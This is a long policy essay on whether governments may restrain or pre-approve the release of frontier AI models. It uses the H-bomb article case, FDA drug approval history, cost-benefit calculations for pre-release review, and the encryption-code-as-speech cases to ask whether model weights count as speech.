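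He then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage freedom of the press, but people can overturn a judge's error or repeal a bad law. If he wrongly allowed it, the mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

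Mark and Scher's argument for acting before an AI disaster has the same form, and I think the difficulty with both is probability.

 

Morland's article could lead to annihilation only if a country wanted a hydrogen bomb, had the industry to build one, lacked exactly this knowledge, and later used the weapon. The government claimed only that publication would make the spread of such weapons more likely. Warren still found the harm direct and immediate, because he counted the faster spread of bomb-making ability as the harm itself. A regulator could do the same with AI by treating an increase in what a novice can do as the harm, without waiting for an attack. That would make Stewart's test much easier to meet, but not Brennan's, because Brennan wanted proof of an event like the sinking of a ship.

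Warren would have preferred a settlement. He offered the parties a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, who would have ten days to work on the disputed passages. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested settling out of court, warning that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, would cause similar conflicts. The parties did not agree to mediation, so Warren issued the injunction.

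Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports containing the same key concepts as the magazine's article, and the reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found one of them there, and the magazine's lawyers relied on both to argue that the injunction no longer served any purpose. In June 1979 Warren refused to lift it. He held that a mistaken release did not put the reports in the public domain, though he admitted he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them.

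Then Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a bomb design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. On Saturday 15 September the government got a court order against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on Sunday, and on Monday the government dropped both cases, as The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) reported. A Justice Department spokesman said the letter had exposed the three concepts the government was trying to protect, and that other countries would now find it easier to build the bomb. A lawyer for the magazine said the government had finally realised "that prior restraint doesn't work".

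The lawsuit probably helped the information spread. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that official statements in the case had in effect confirmed Morland's design, and a copy of their complaint reached Hansen. Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* that Energy Department officials suspected sympathetic scientists at the laboratories of helping the writers.

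Morland's article had been due in the May issue and came out in November, so the injunction delayed it by six months. It is hard to say whether the delay did any good. A letter to an editor on Western Washington University's *Does Censorship Make Us Safer?* page points out that there is no evidence anyone built a bomb because of the article, but a government that had used it would hardly have said so. Warren had argued that a delay can matter when the weapon is terrible enough.

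A ban on an AI model might hold for longer, because a hobbyist who can write a letter cannot train a frontier model. But it would not bind developers abroad, such as the makers of Kimi K3. The case also has little authority as a precedent, because it produced only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could decide whether he was right.

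### Discounting a harm by its improbability

Warren compared the two mistakes without estimating how likely either was. Three years earlier, in *Nebraska Press Assn. v. Stuart* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court had used a formula that does include probability. A man was awaiting trial for several murders in Nebraska, and the judge feared that press reports would make it impossible to find an unbiased jury. He forbade the press to report the man's confessions and other facts that strongly implicated him. The order had expired and the man had been convicted by the time the Supreme Court ruled, but all nine justices agreed that the order was unconstitutional.

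Chief Justice Burger, writing for five justices, asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restraint. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart*, the formula came from *Dennis v. United States* (1951), which upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders.

The simplest way to apply the formula is to multiply the size of the harm by its probability. The Court did not do this arithmetic, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose a newspaper wants to print the names of police informants, and this has a one in five chance of leading to ten deaths. The expected harm is 0.2 × 10, or two deaths. Now suppose releasing some technical information has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. The expected harm is 0.00001 × 100,000,000, or 1,000 deaths. By this measure the second case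 is 500 times as serious, even though the release would almost certainly hurt nobody.

Under Stewart's test the government would lose the second case immediately, because the harm is far from certain. The two tests therefore differ most over harms that are very unlikely but very large, which include many of the worst fears about frontier models.

The formula's answer depends on a probability that nobody can check. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 100 million, the expected harm falls to one death, less than in the case of the informants. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened, and an official who imagines a large enough disaster could use the formula to ban almost anything. Stewart's test has the opposite defect, since a government that has to be sure will act too late to prevent some disasters that happen only once.

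Burger's formula also requires that the restraint be necessary to avoid the danger, a condition people tend to forget. He considered whether the trial judge could have protected the jury in other ways, such as moving or postponing the trial, and whether the order would have worked. The murders took place in a community of 850 people, where rumours would have spread without newspapers. If a ban on the technical information in the second example would remove only a tenth of the risk, because others would soon publish it, the ban would prevent 100 expected deaths instead of 1,000. A similar discount would have weakened the case against *The Progressive*.

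The formula did not help the government in Nebraska, because Burger found the judge's fears about jurors too speculative. Brennan, joined by Stewart and Marshall, would have ruled out such orders more firmly. Nebraska Public Media's *Ironclad free press ruling remains unchallenged 40 years after Nebraska case* quotes him as writing that the decision to publish "is for editors, not judges".

### Permits, products and conduct

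Officials refuse permission for many things without having to meet any of these tests. Chicago's Park District, for instance, required a permit for large events in its parks. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas et al. v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the district could refuse a permit on any of 13 grounds, but had to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal. UPI (2002) reported that the grounds included an incomplete form, an unpaid fee and a lie on the application. Campaigners for legal marijuana, who had applied several times to hold rallies, argued that the district should have to follow *Freedman*.

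The Court unanimously disagreed. Middle Tennessee State University's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* quotes Justice Antonin Scalia as writing that *Freedman* dealt with "subject-matter censorship", whereas Chicago's rules applied to an event whatever its message. The district therefore did not have to go to court to defend a refusal, and the rejected applicant had to sue. The Court had struck down Maryland's film law partly because it used the same arrangement. The Court still required clear standards and effective review by a judge, because an official with vague powers can favour the speakers he likes.

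Courts and agencies also restrict words when they regulate business. In the Pentagon Papers case, White noted that the National Labor Relations Board orders employers to stop threatening workers and the Federal Trade Commission orders companies to stop unfair practices. These orders, he wrote, often limit what people may say or write. Copyright owners can also get injunctions, and Burger observed that the *Times* had copyrighted its articles on the Vietnam history and might ask a court to stop other newspapers from using them. White thought all these orders were quite different from an order against news about the government, because they were based on statutes and the government was not suppressing information about its own affairs.

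Licences for products and conduct resemble the film board even less. A building inspector who refuses a permit does not have to prove to a judge that the building would collapse. How a court classifies an activity therefore largely determines who has to prove what and who has to sue.

| What the court thinks the restraint is about | Who has to prove the case | Who has to go to court | Who probably wins if the evidence is thin |
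| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News about public affairs | The government, almost to certainty | The government | The publisher |
| Films that may be obscene | The censor | The censor, within a short fixed period | The exhibitor |
| Use of a park, whatever the message | The official needs a ground listed in the rules | The rejected applicant | The official, if the rules are clear |
| A product or conduct | Usually the applicant | The rejected applicant | The regulator |

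Suppose tests cannot settle whether a new AI model would help someone make a weapon. If a court treats the release as publication, the agency has to prove the danger and will probably lose. If the court treats the model as a product, the developer may have to prove, on the same evidence, that the model is safe before selling it. Judges faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption code.

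Warren barred only the technical passages of Morland's article, and the magazine could have printed the rest of its argument against secrecy. A judge could not easily limit an order this way for model weights, because the dangerous knowledge is not in a separate part that a developer can remove. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, but users can undo that training if the weights are public. An order against an open-weight release would therefore usually have to block the whole model, including its harmless uses.

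## Drug approval as a model for certifying AI

New medicines are the best-known example of a product that an American company may not sell until a regulator is convinced it is safe. The company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the evidence, and if the evidence is too weak, the drug stays off the market. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested the same arrangement for AI. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that models should be released "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the industry and some people in the White House resisted the idea, and the White House chose a lighter executive order.

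The idea of FDA-style approval for AI came back in October, when the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for such a system, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Hinton said that a drug maker spends roughly a billion dollars convincing the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least a similar requirement.

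### How the burden fell on the maker

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had checked whether the liquid was poisonous. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a chemical closely related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining supply.

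A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress for five years, and *Part II*, a page of the FDA's official history, credits the public outcry with getting it passed. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Seidman (1977) explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the company could start selling after sixty days if the FDA had not rejected the application. The 1938 system was therefore a waiting period during which the FDA could refuse a drug, and an overworked agency approved drugs by not acting in time.

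The next change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had blocked its approval because she thought the testing was inadequate. But the 1938 Act exempted drugs that doctors were still investigating, and almost nobody supervised the investigations. Seidman reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and about 20,000 patients took the drug. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

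Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. A company now needed the FDA's explicit approval, where previously the agency's silence had been enough. It had to show that the drug was effective as well as safe, using well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA's *Part III* adds that the amendments tightened control over trials and required patients' informed consent. Applications also grew much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted a 27-page report for a product it introduced in 1938, while its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine ran to more than 72,000 pages in 167 volumes.

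In an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide births and has caused deaths ever since by reducing the number of new drugs. They have a point about the law's efficacy requirement, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. But the law also restricted casual testing, which led to all ten of the American births Seidman counts.

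### The case for certifying first

The usual alternative to approval is to let companies sell what they like and make them pay for the damage. This works badly when the damage is permanent. Compensation from Massengill could not bring back a child, and a developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

Liability also stops at the value of the company. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion releases a model that could do $100 billion of damage. If it does, the developer goes bankrupt, and the victims or taxpayers bear the other $80 billion. The developer therefore has a financial reason to count only the first $20 billion when it decides how much to spend on testing. Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap, though an insurer would struggle to set a premium for a disaster that has never happened.

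Competition makes the temptation worse. A company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each may test less than it would like to. Salvador calls this "safety skimping" and counts it among the main reasons for regulation. A rule removes the disadvantage of being careful among the companies it binds, but not against competitors in countries where it doesn't apply.

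Buyers can't easily correct the problem because they can't see it. Patients rely on doctors to judge a drug, and doctors rely heavily on what the manufacturer tells them. Seidman notes that drug companies made bolder claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where the rules were looser, than in the United States. He took this as a sign that concern for reputation was not enough to keep them honest. Someone who uses an AI model through a website knows even less about the model. An approval rule gives the developer a strong reason to collect and hand over evidence of safety, since it can't sell the model otherwise.

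Irreversible harm is the strongest of these arguments for requiring a licence specifically. A law requiring companies to publish their test results would address much of the secrecy without stopping any release.

### What the 1962 law cost

Companies introduced far fewer new drugs after 1962. The average fell from 41.5 new chemical entities a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before. These figures appear in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, by the economist Peltzman (1973), the best-known attempt to estimate the law's cost.

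New drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, so Peltzman had to estimate how many there would have been without the amendments. He built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962, and it explained about 80 per cent of the variation, including nearly all the fall after 1959. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the period after 1962. The actual number was about 25 a year lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

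Fifteen yearly observations are few for a model like this, and his comparison with Britain is probably more persuasive. In 1960 and 1961, the American market received 1.13 times as many new drugs as the British market. From 1966 to 1971, the ratio was 0.52.

The efficacy rule was meant to keep out useless drugs, so a fall in the number of new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman looked for evidence that the FDA had kept out bad drugs in particular. In evaluations by the American Medical Association, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 appeared ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. He thought this apparent improvement was statistically shaky, and patients had wasted little money on the bad drugs because doctors gradually stopped prescribing them. He concluded that "an arbitrary marketing quota" would have produced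 much the same data. By Peltzman's estimates, as reported by Seidman, consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $300–400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information and another $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973, pointing out that the decline began before 1962, which Peltzman's model had already allowed for. It also argued that he was counting the wrong thing, because the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. This is a better objection, though it depends on who decides which drugs are important. Peltzman answered that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged him to name one valuable drug that British patients could get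 and Americans could not. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, reluctantly named two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol was later found to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s.

The pharmacologist William Wardell had more success because he compared individual drugs. He concluded that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs early than it had lost through side effects. The FDA took this seriously, and in 1974 one of its directors retracted the claim that Americans were missing nothing. It emerged that the agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that one reviewer had been able to block them, and that he distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already.

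That reviewer was an extreme case of a general problem. When the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and appear at hearings, but people who die because it delayed a good drug do not know that the drug would have saved them. The FDA's commissioner complained in the 1970s that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved, but that he could not find one on a drug it had failed to approve. Justice Brennan expected film censors to lean towards refusal because censoring was their job. Drug regulators lean the same way because they are blamed only for approving harmful drugs, and an AI regulator would be in the same position.

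Peltzman's result applies to AI less directly than critics of licensing sometimes suggest. The FDA had reviewed drugs for safety since 1938, so he mainly measured the effect of also requiring proof of efficacy, and nobody proposes that AI companies should have to prove that their models are useful. His article left drug safety to a longer study. According to Seidman, he made a speculative attempt there to weigh it, and suspected that society would gain by accepting more risk of another thalidomide for faster medical advances. His finding that a heavier burden of proof can greatly reduce the number of new products, including good ones, does apply to AI.

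### What happened when reviews got faster

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and the agency promised faster decisions in return. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency aims to decide 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs.

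Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that faster access to drugs saved patients between 180,000 and 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that all the drugs from the period that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000 years. If they were right, the FDA had been far too slow.

Their answer depends heavily on one drug. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 per cent of those people died and each lost about 16 years, Vioxx alone took more than 600,000 years of life, about twice the highest estimate of the years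 that faster reviews had saved. An FDA official dismissed such deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and a slower review might also have approved Vioxx. Still, the harm from one bad approval may have outweighed the benefit of years of good ones, which is what advocates of AI licensing fear.

The deadlines may also have affected the quality of decisions. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two colleagues found that the FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline, and that these drugs were more likely to run into safety problems later. The Harvard Gazette (2008) quotes the researchers warning of "unintended consequences". The Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the finding. The study suggests that some reviewers with little time left and an unfinished file approved the drug rather than refuse it or miss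 the deadline.

Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, also points out that while they wait for approval, many people turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, which may be unsafe or useless. Estimates of the cost of delay usually leave this out. Similarly, a business that can't get a new American model might use a foreign open-weight one that nobody has reviewed. Mulligan also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits.

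### Carpenter on approval for frontier AI

Carpenter has written at length about the FDA and does not oppose approval regulation. But in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying the FDA's approval process would suit frontier AI badly.

Drug approval is hard to adapt to AI partly because the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed substance that the FDA approves for stated uses. A developer can update a model every few weeks, and its customers can train it further or connect it to tools that let it send emails and run software. If every change needs a new approval, the regulator will never catch up, but if none does, the model people use may soon differ greatly from the one that was approved. The work is also spread among many companies, so it isn't obvious whether the developer, the data centre owner or the firm that builds an application should have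 to seek approval.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to "Knightian uncertainty", in which people can't reliably estimate the probability of an outcome. A drug trial with 3,000 patients produces a rate of side effects, with a margin of error. No comparable trial exists for estimating the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic. Harm from a model might also spread from one person or system to others, whereas most drugs can harm only the people who take them.

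An AI model can also pose a risk before release. Smith warned that a rival state could steal an unreleased model, and Salvador, who favours approval, regards this as the most worrying possibility. A poisonous drug harms nobody while it sits in a warehouse, but the comparison with drugs still applies because the thalidomide births in the United States also happened before approval. Congress responded by requiring companies to submit their testing plans to the FDA in advance.

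Salvador proposes a similar scheme, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs. A developer would need authorisation before training a model with more than a certain amount of computation. This would depend on security measures and on estimates of what the model could do. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for that model, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for its release. Writing new requirements for each model is a sensible answer to the problem of defining the product. However, Salvador admits that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee safety, or reliable experiments to test them.

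Carpenter and Ezell think part of the idea can still work if governments learn as they go. They expect better testing methods and experience with other AI regulation to overcome some of the difficulties. The FDA developed this way, with a weak safety review in 1938 and a strict one in 1962. But each step followed a disaster, which is an unattractive way to learn if the first AI disaster could be very large.

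### The innovation objection

Daniel Castro made the opposing case in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in May 2026. He rejects the comparison with drugs altogether because he sees models as information products, closer to software or publishing. Most of his argument is practical, though, and would matter even if a court classed models as ordinary products.

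He begins with delay. Developers produce new models every few months, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Salvador admires the same agency because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people in an aircraft the agency had certified, so a slow review doesn't guarantee a safe aircraft. An AI review needn't take nearly as long, because evaluators can run many tests in days and don't have to follow patients for years, as drug trials may. Third Way, which supports compulsory vetting, accepts that the FDA can take years and wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. The FDA's experience suggests that a deadline helps only if the agency has enough staff to meet it.

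Delay also keeps useful things from people. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A regulator that held back such a model completely would leave those flaws for someone else to find. But the Firefox team had early access, and Third Way proposes a policy of giving the same to those who defend critical infrastructure, which would keep some of the benefit during a review.

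Castro also expects compliance costs to discourage experiments. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, adds that compulsory vetting would damage competition. Large companies can produce 72,000 pages more easily than small ones, and Peltzman found that the 1962 law had weakened competition among drug makers. The standard reply is that a licence would apply only above a high threshold of computation. A company that can spend $100 million or more on training a model can probably pay for a review. This is convincing for now, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. The government would eventually have to either lower the threshold, which would bring in smaller companies, or let dangerous models go unreviewed.

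Castro thinks licensing would do little for safety to make up for these drawbacks, because foreign developers would go on releasing open-weight models and determined criminals would use them. He thinks governments should instead fix the real weakness, insecure software, which hackers exploited long before frontier AI. A national licence might gain a few months, as with Kimi K3, but the value of that time depends on whether defenders use it to repair their systems.

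His last worry is that a government that could hold up every release could punish a company it disliked, and he gives the example of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Supporters of vetting answer that the White House can already do this informally, as it showed when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Even the Cato Institute, which considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, argues that a process set by Congress would at least require officials to publish their reasons and let companies appeal. This argument supports replacing an arbitrary power with a regulated one, so it would be weaker if Congress created the new process but left the old powers in place.

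Castro wants more money for CAISI and continued voluntary testing instead of approval. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, so developers are cooperating. Third Way objects that developers can stop cooperating whenever they like, and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic work. It asks for at least $100 million a year. Both sides want more funding for CAISI but disagree about what should happen when it finds something alarming and the developer still wants to release the model.

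### Weighing the two errors

A simple calculation shows what this disagreement depends on. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Review before release pays if

p × s × H > d × B + (1 − p) × f × L

The left side is the harm that the review prevents, where p is the chance that a model is dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that the review catches, and H is the harm a dangerous model would do. The right side is the loss that the review causes. The review delays every model by d months, with B in benefits lost each month, and wrongly blocks a share f of the safe models, with a loss of L each time.

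Suppose that review catches half of the dangerous models, each of which would do $100 billion of harm. Suppose also that each month of delay costs $0.4 billion, and that review wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe models, at a loss of $1 billion each. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, review with one month's delay prevents an expected $50 billion × p of harm and costs $0.4 billion plus $0.05 billion × (1 − p). The benefit exceeds the cost if p is above about 0.9 per cent, or one model in 110. With three months' delay, p has to exceed 2.5 per cent, or one in 40.

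Changing one number at a time gives these thresholds for p:

| Assumption | One month's delay | Three months' delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Review wrongly blocks 20% of safe models | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Review catches only 10% of dangerous models | 4.5% | 12.4% |
| A dangerous model does $10 billion of harm | 8.9% | 24.8% |
| A dangerous model does $1 trillion of harm | 0.09% | 0.25% |

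Wrongly blocked models matter little here because they are rare, while the review delays every model. The quality of the tests matters much more. Castro's point about foreign models also applies, since a review prevents less harm if criminals can soon get the same abilities elsewhere. This has the same effect as a lower s.

The calculation also shows when a faster review is worthwhile. If p is 5 per cent, cutting a review from three months to one saves $0.8 billion, but each additional percentage point of dangerous models that the review misses costs $0.05 billion. The slower review is therefore better if the faster one lowers the share caught from 50 per cent to less than 34 per cent.

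This calculation assumes that p is known. Suppose that some experts put it at 0.1 per cent and others at 10 per cent. With a month's delay, review loses $0.4 billion per model if the lower estimate is right and gains about $4.6 billion if the higher one is. A regulator who gives the lower estimate 90 per cent of the weight gets an average p of 1.09 per cent, and review saves slightly more than it costs. If the lower estimate gets 95 per cent, the average drops to about 0.6 per cent and review costs more than it saves. Knightian uncertainty means in practice that nobody could defend a choice between those two weightings on the evidence.

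A regulator could instead ignore weights and choose the policy with the smaller worst mistake. With these numbers it would choose review, because $0.4 billion is much less than $4.6 billion. But the result depends on the most pessimistic estimate it is willing to consider. If the highest credible p is 1 per cent, skipping review forgoes at most about $0.05 billion per model, and the regulator would skip review under the same rule. Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" reasoning in the hydrogen bomb case had the same weakness.

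Experience will narrow the range only slowly. If developers released 40 models and none caused a disaster, p could still be as high as 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It would take about 330 releases without a disaster to show that p was below 0.9 per cent, and even then only if the next model is no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

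## Encryption code and the dispute over whether model weights are speech

Requiring approval for AI models, as for drugs, assumes that a model is a product. Courts have found it hard to decide whether software is a product since the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption programs as weapons and a graduate student argued that his program was speech. Lawyers who disagree about model weights today largely disagree about what his case and two later ones decided.

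### Daniel Bernstein's export licence

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies depend on reading foreign communications, and the government tried to slow the spread of good encryption by requiring a licence to export it.

Bernstein was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he devised an encryption method that he called Snuffle. He had noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a string that is hard to turn back into the original. Snuffle could turn such a function into an encryption system, so it was partly a demonstration that the rules made no sense. He wrote it up as an academic paper and as less than four printed pages of source code, the text a programmer writes. He later added a plain-English version of the code. The code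 left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything on its own.

Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. Officials answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence even to publish his paper describing it. They dropped the claim about the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued. In 1996 President Clinton moved these controls to the Commerce Department, and Bernstein challenged the new rules as well.

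*Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit decision, summarised the Commerce Department's rules on exporting encryption code. Posting code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author took steps to keep it from going abroad. The rules exempted code printed in a book but not the same code on a floppy disk. Officials judged whether each export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave them no more specific guidance. They had 90 days to decide an application or pass it to the president, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", but they could not go to court.

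In May 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first had to decide whether source code was expression. She found that cryptographers use it to explain their ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". A computer cannot run source code until another program has translated it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine follows.

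The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can operate a computer without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher replied that having a practical function does not remove code's protection as speech. Otherwise, she wrote, the government could restrain speech as soon as computers could respond to spoken commands. Her example is now common, since people operate AI models in ordinary English.

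She then applied the *Freedman* safeguards. The rules failed because they set no time limit on referrals to the president and allowed no appeal to a court. She did not need to decide whether the government also had to be the one to start court proceedings. She cited evidence that some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves. In a National Research Council report, software vendors had complained that they had good reason to keep quiet about export controls because they were at the regulators' mercy. A developer waiting for an AI licence would have the same reason to keep quiet.

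The ruling was narrow. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive and left open whether object code is. The government also had not argued that Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, the exception the justices discussed in the Pentagon Papers case. A government trying to stop a dangerous AI model would argue this, so *Bernstein* is little help in predicting how much evidence it would need.

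Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used his code to teach, but thought most people wanted encryption code to encrypt things rather than to read it. He saw exporting the code as like exporting a tool. In his view, Bernstein could claim protection for his own academic work but could not have the rules struck down for everybody. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but thought Nelson had a point, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

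In September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to have a larger group of them rehear the case, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the May opinion. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the government then settled and let Bernstein post his code. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to the district court. Bernstein complained that the new rules were still too burdensome. In 2003 Judge Marilyn Patel, who had ruled for him in the 1990s, held that he no longer had standing, the stake in a dispute that a person needs to sue.

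The opinion people most often cite for the slogan "code is speech" therefore has no legal force. Other judges have kept citing it because they find its reasoning useful.

### Two courts that protected code and let its function count

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs came under the export rules. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but might need a licence to send the same chapter electronically. He sued without applying for a licence and lost in the trial court.

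In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. It said judges should consider the code's function when they weigh the government's reasons for a restriction under intermediate scrutiny. National security might outweigh Junger's interest in publishing, but the court found that the evidence so far did not settle this. Because the Commerce Department had just changed its rules, the court sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing system was lawful.

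*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) arose when film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. As Rozenshtein recounts, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the First Amendment covered the program's source code but upheld an order against distributing it. The judges saw the order as aimed at what the program did, with only an incidental effect on speech. A Fifth Circuit judge later cited *Corley* in dissent when the majority left in place the government's restrictions on design files for 3D-printed guns.

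These cases allow more government regulation of code than *Bernstein* does, but neither approved a licensing requirement. In *Corley* a judge banned one program that was already in circulation, and nobody had to submit programs to an official beforehand.

### Which part of an AI system a law restricts

Arguments about whether "AI" is speech soon become confused because an AI system has several parts, and the old cases fit some parts much better than others.

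| Part | What it is | Who can read it | Closest earlier dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | The programs that train and run the model | Programmers | *Bernstein* and *Junger* |
| Algorithms | The procedures that those programs carry out | Programmers and mathematicians | Cases on recipes and instructions |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Nobody, without running the model or analysing it by computer | Object code, which *Bernstein* left open |
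| Outputs | The text, images or commands that the model produces | Anyone, if they are text or images | Cases on books and video games |

People disagree even about whether algorithms or weights deserve more protection. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, treats algorithms as instructions, which courts usually let governments regulate under intermediate scrutiny. He regards a language model's weights as data that encode speech, and therefore as pure speech. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, thinks the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights.

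A law on releasing frontier models would normally leave researchers free to publish their papers and source code. The dispute that matters for licensing is therefore whether weights and outputs count as speech.

### The case that weights are not speech

Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, compares the source code of a tiny model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer sees the weights as a list of numbers, and a real model has billions of them. Rozenshtein concludes that weights are much closer to object code than to the text Bernstein wrote, because people use weights mainly to make a computer do something.

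He also borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who thought the judges' reasoning in *Junger* would treat too many things as speech. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make selling padlocks a form of speech. Under the *Junger* reasoning, robbing a bank would also count as speech, because it shows people how to rob one.

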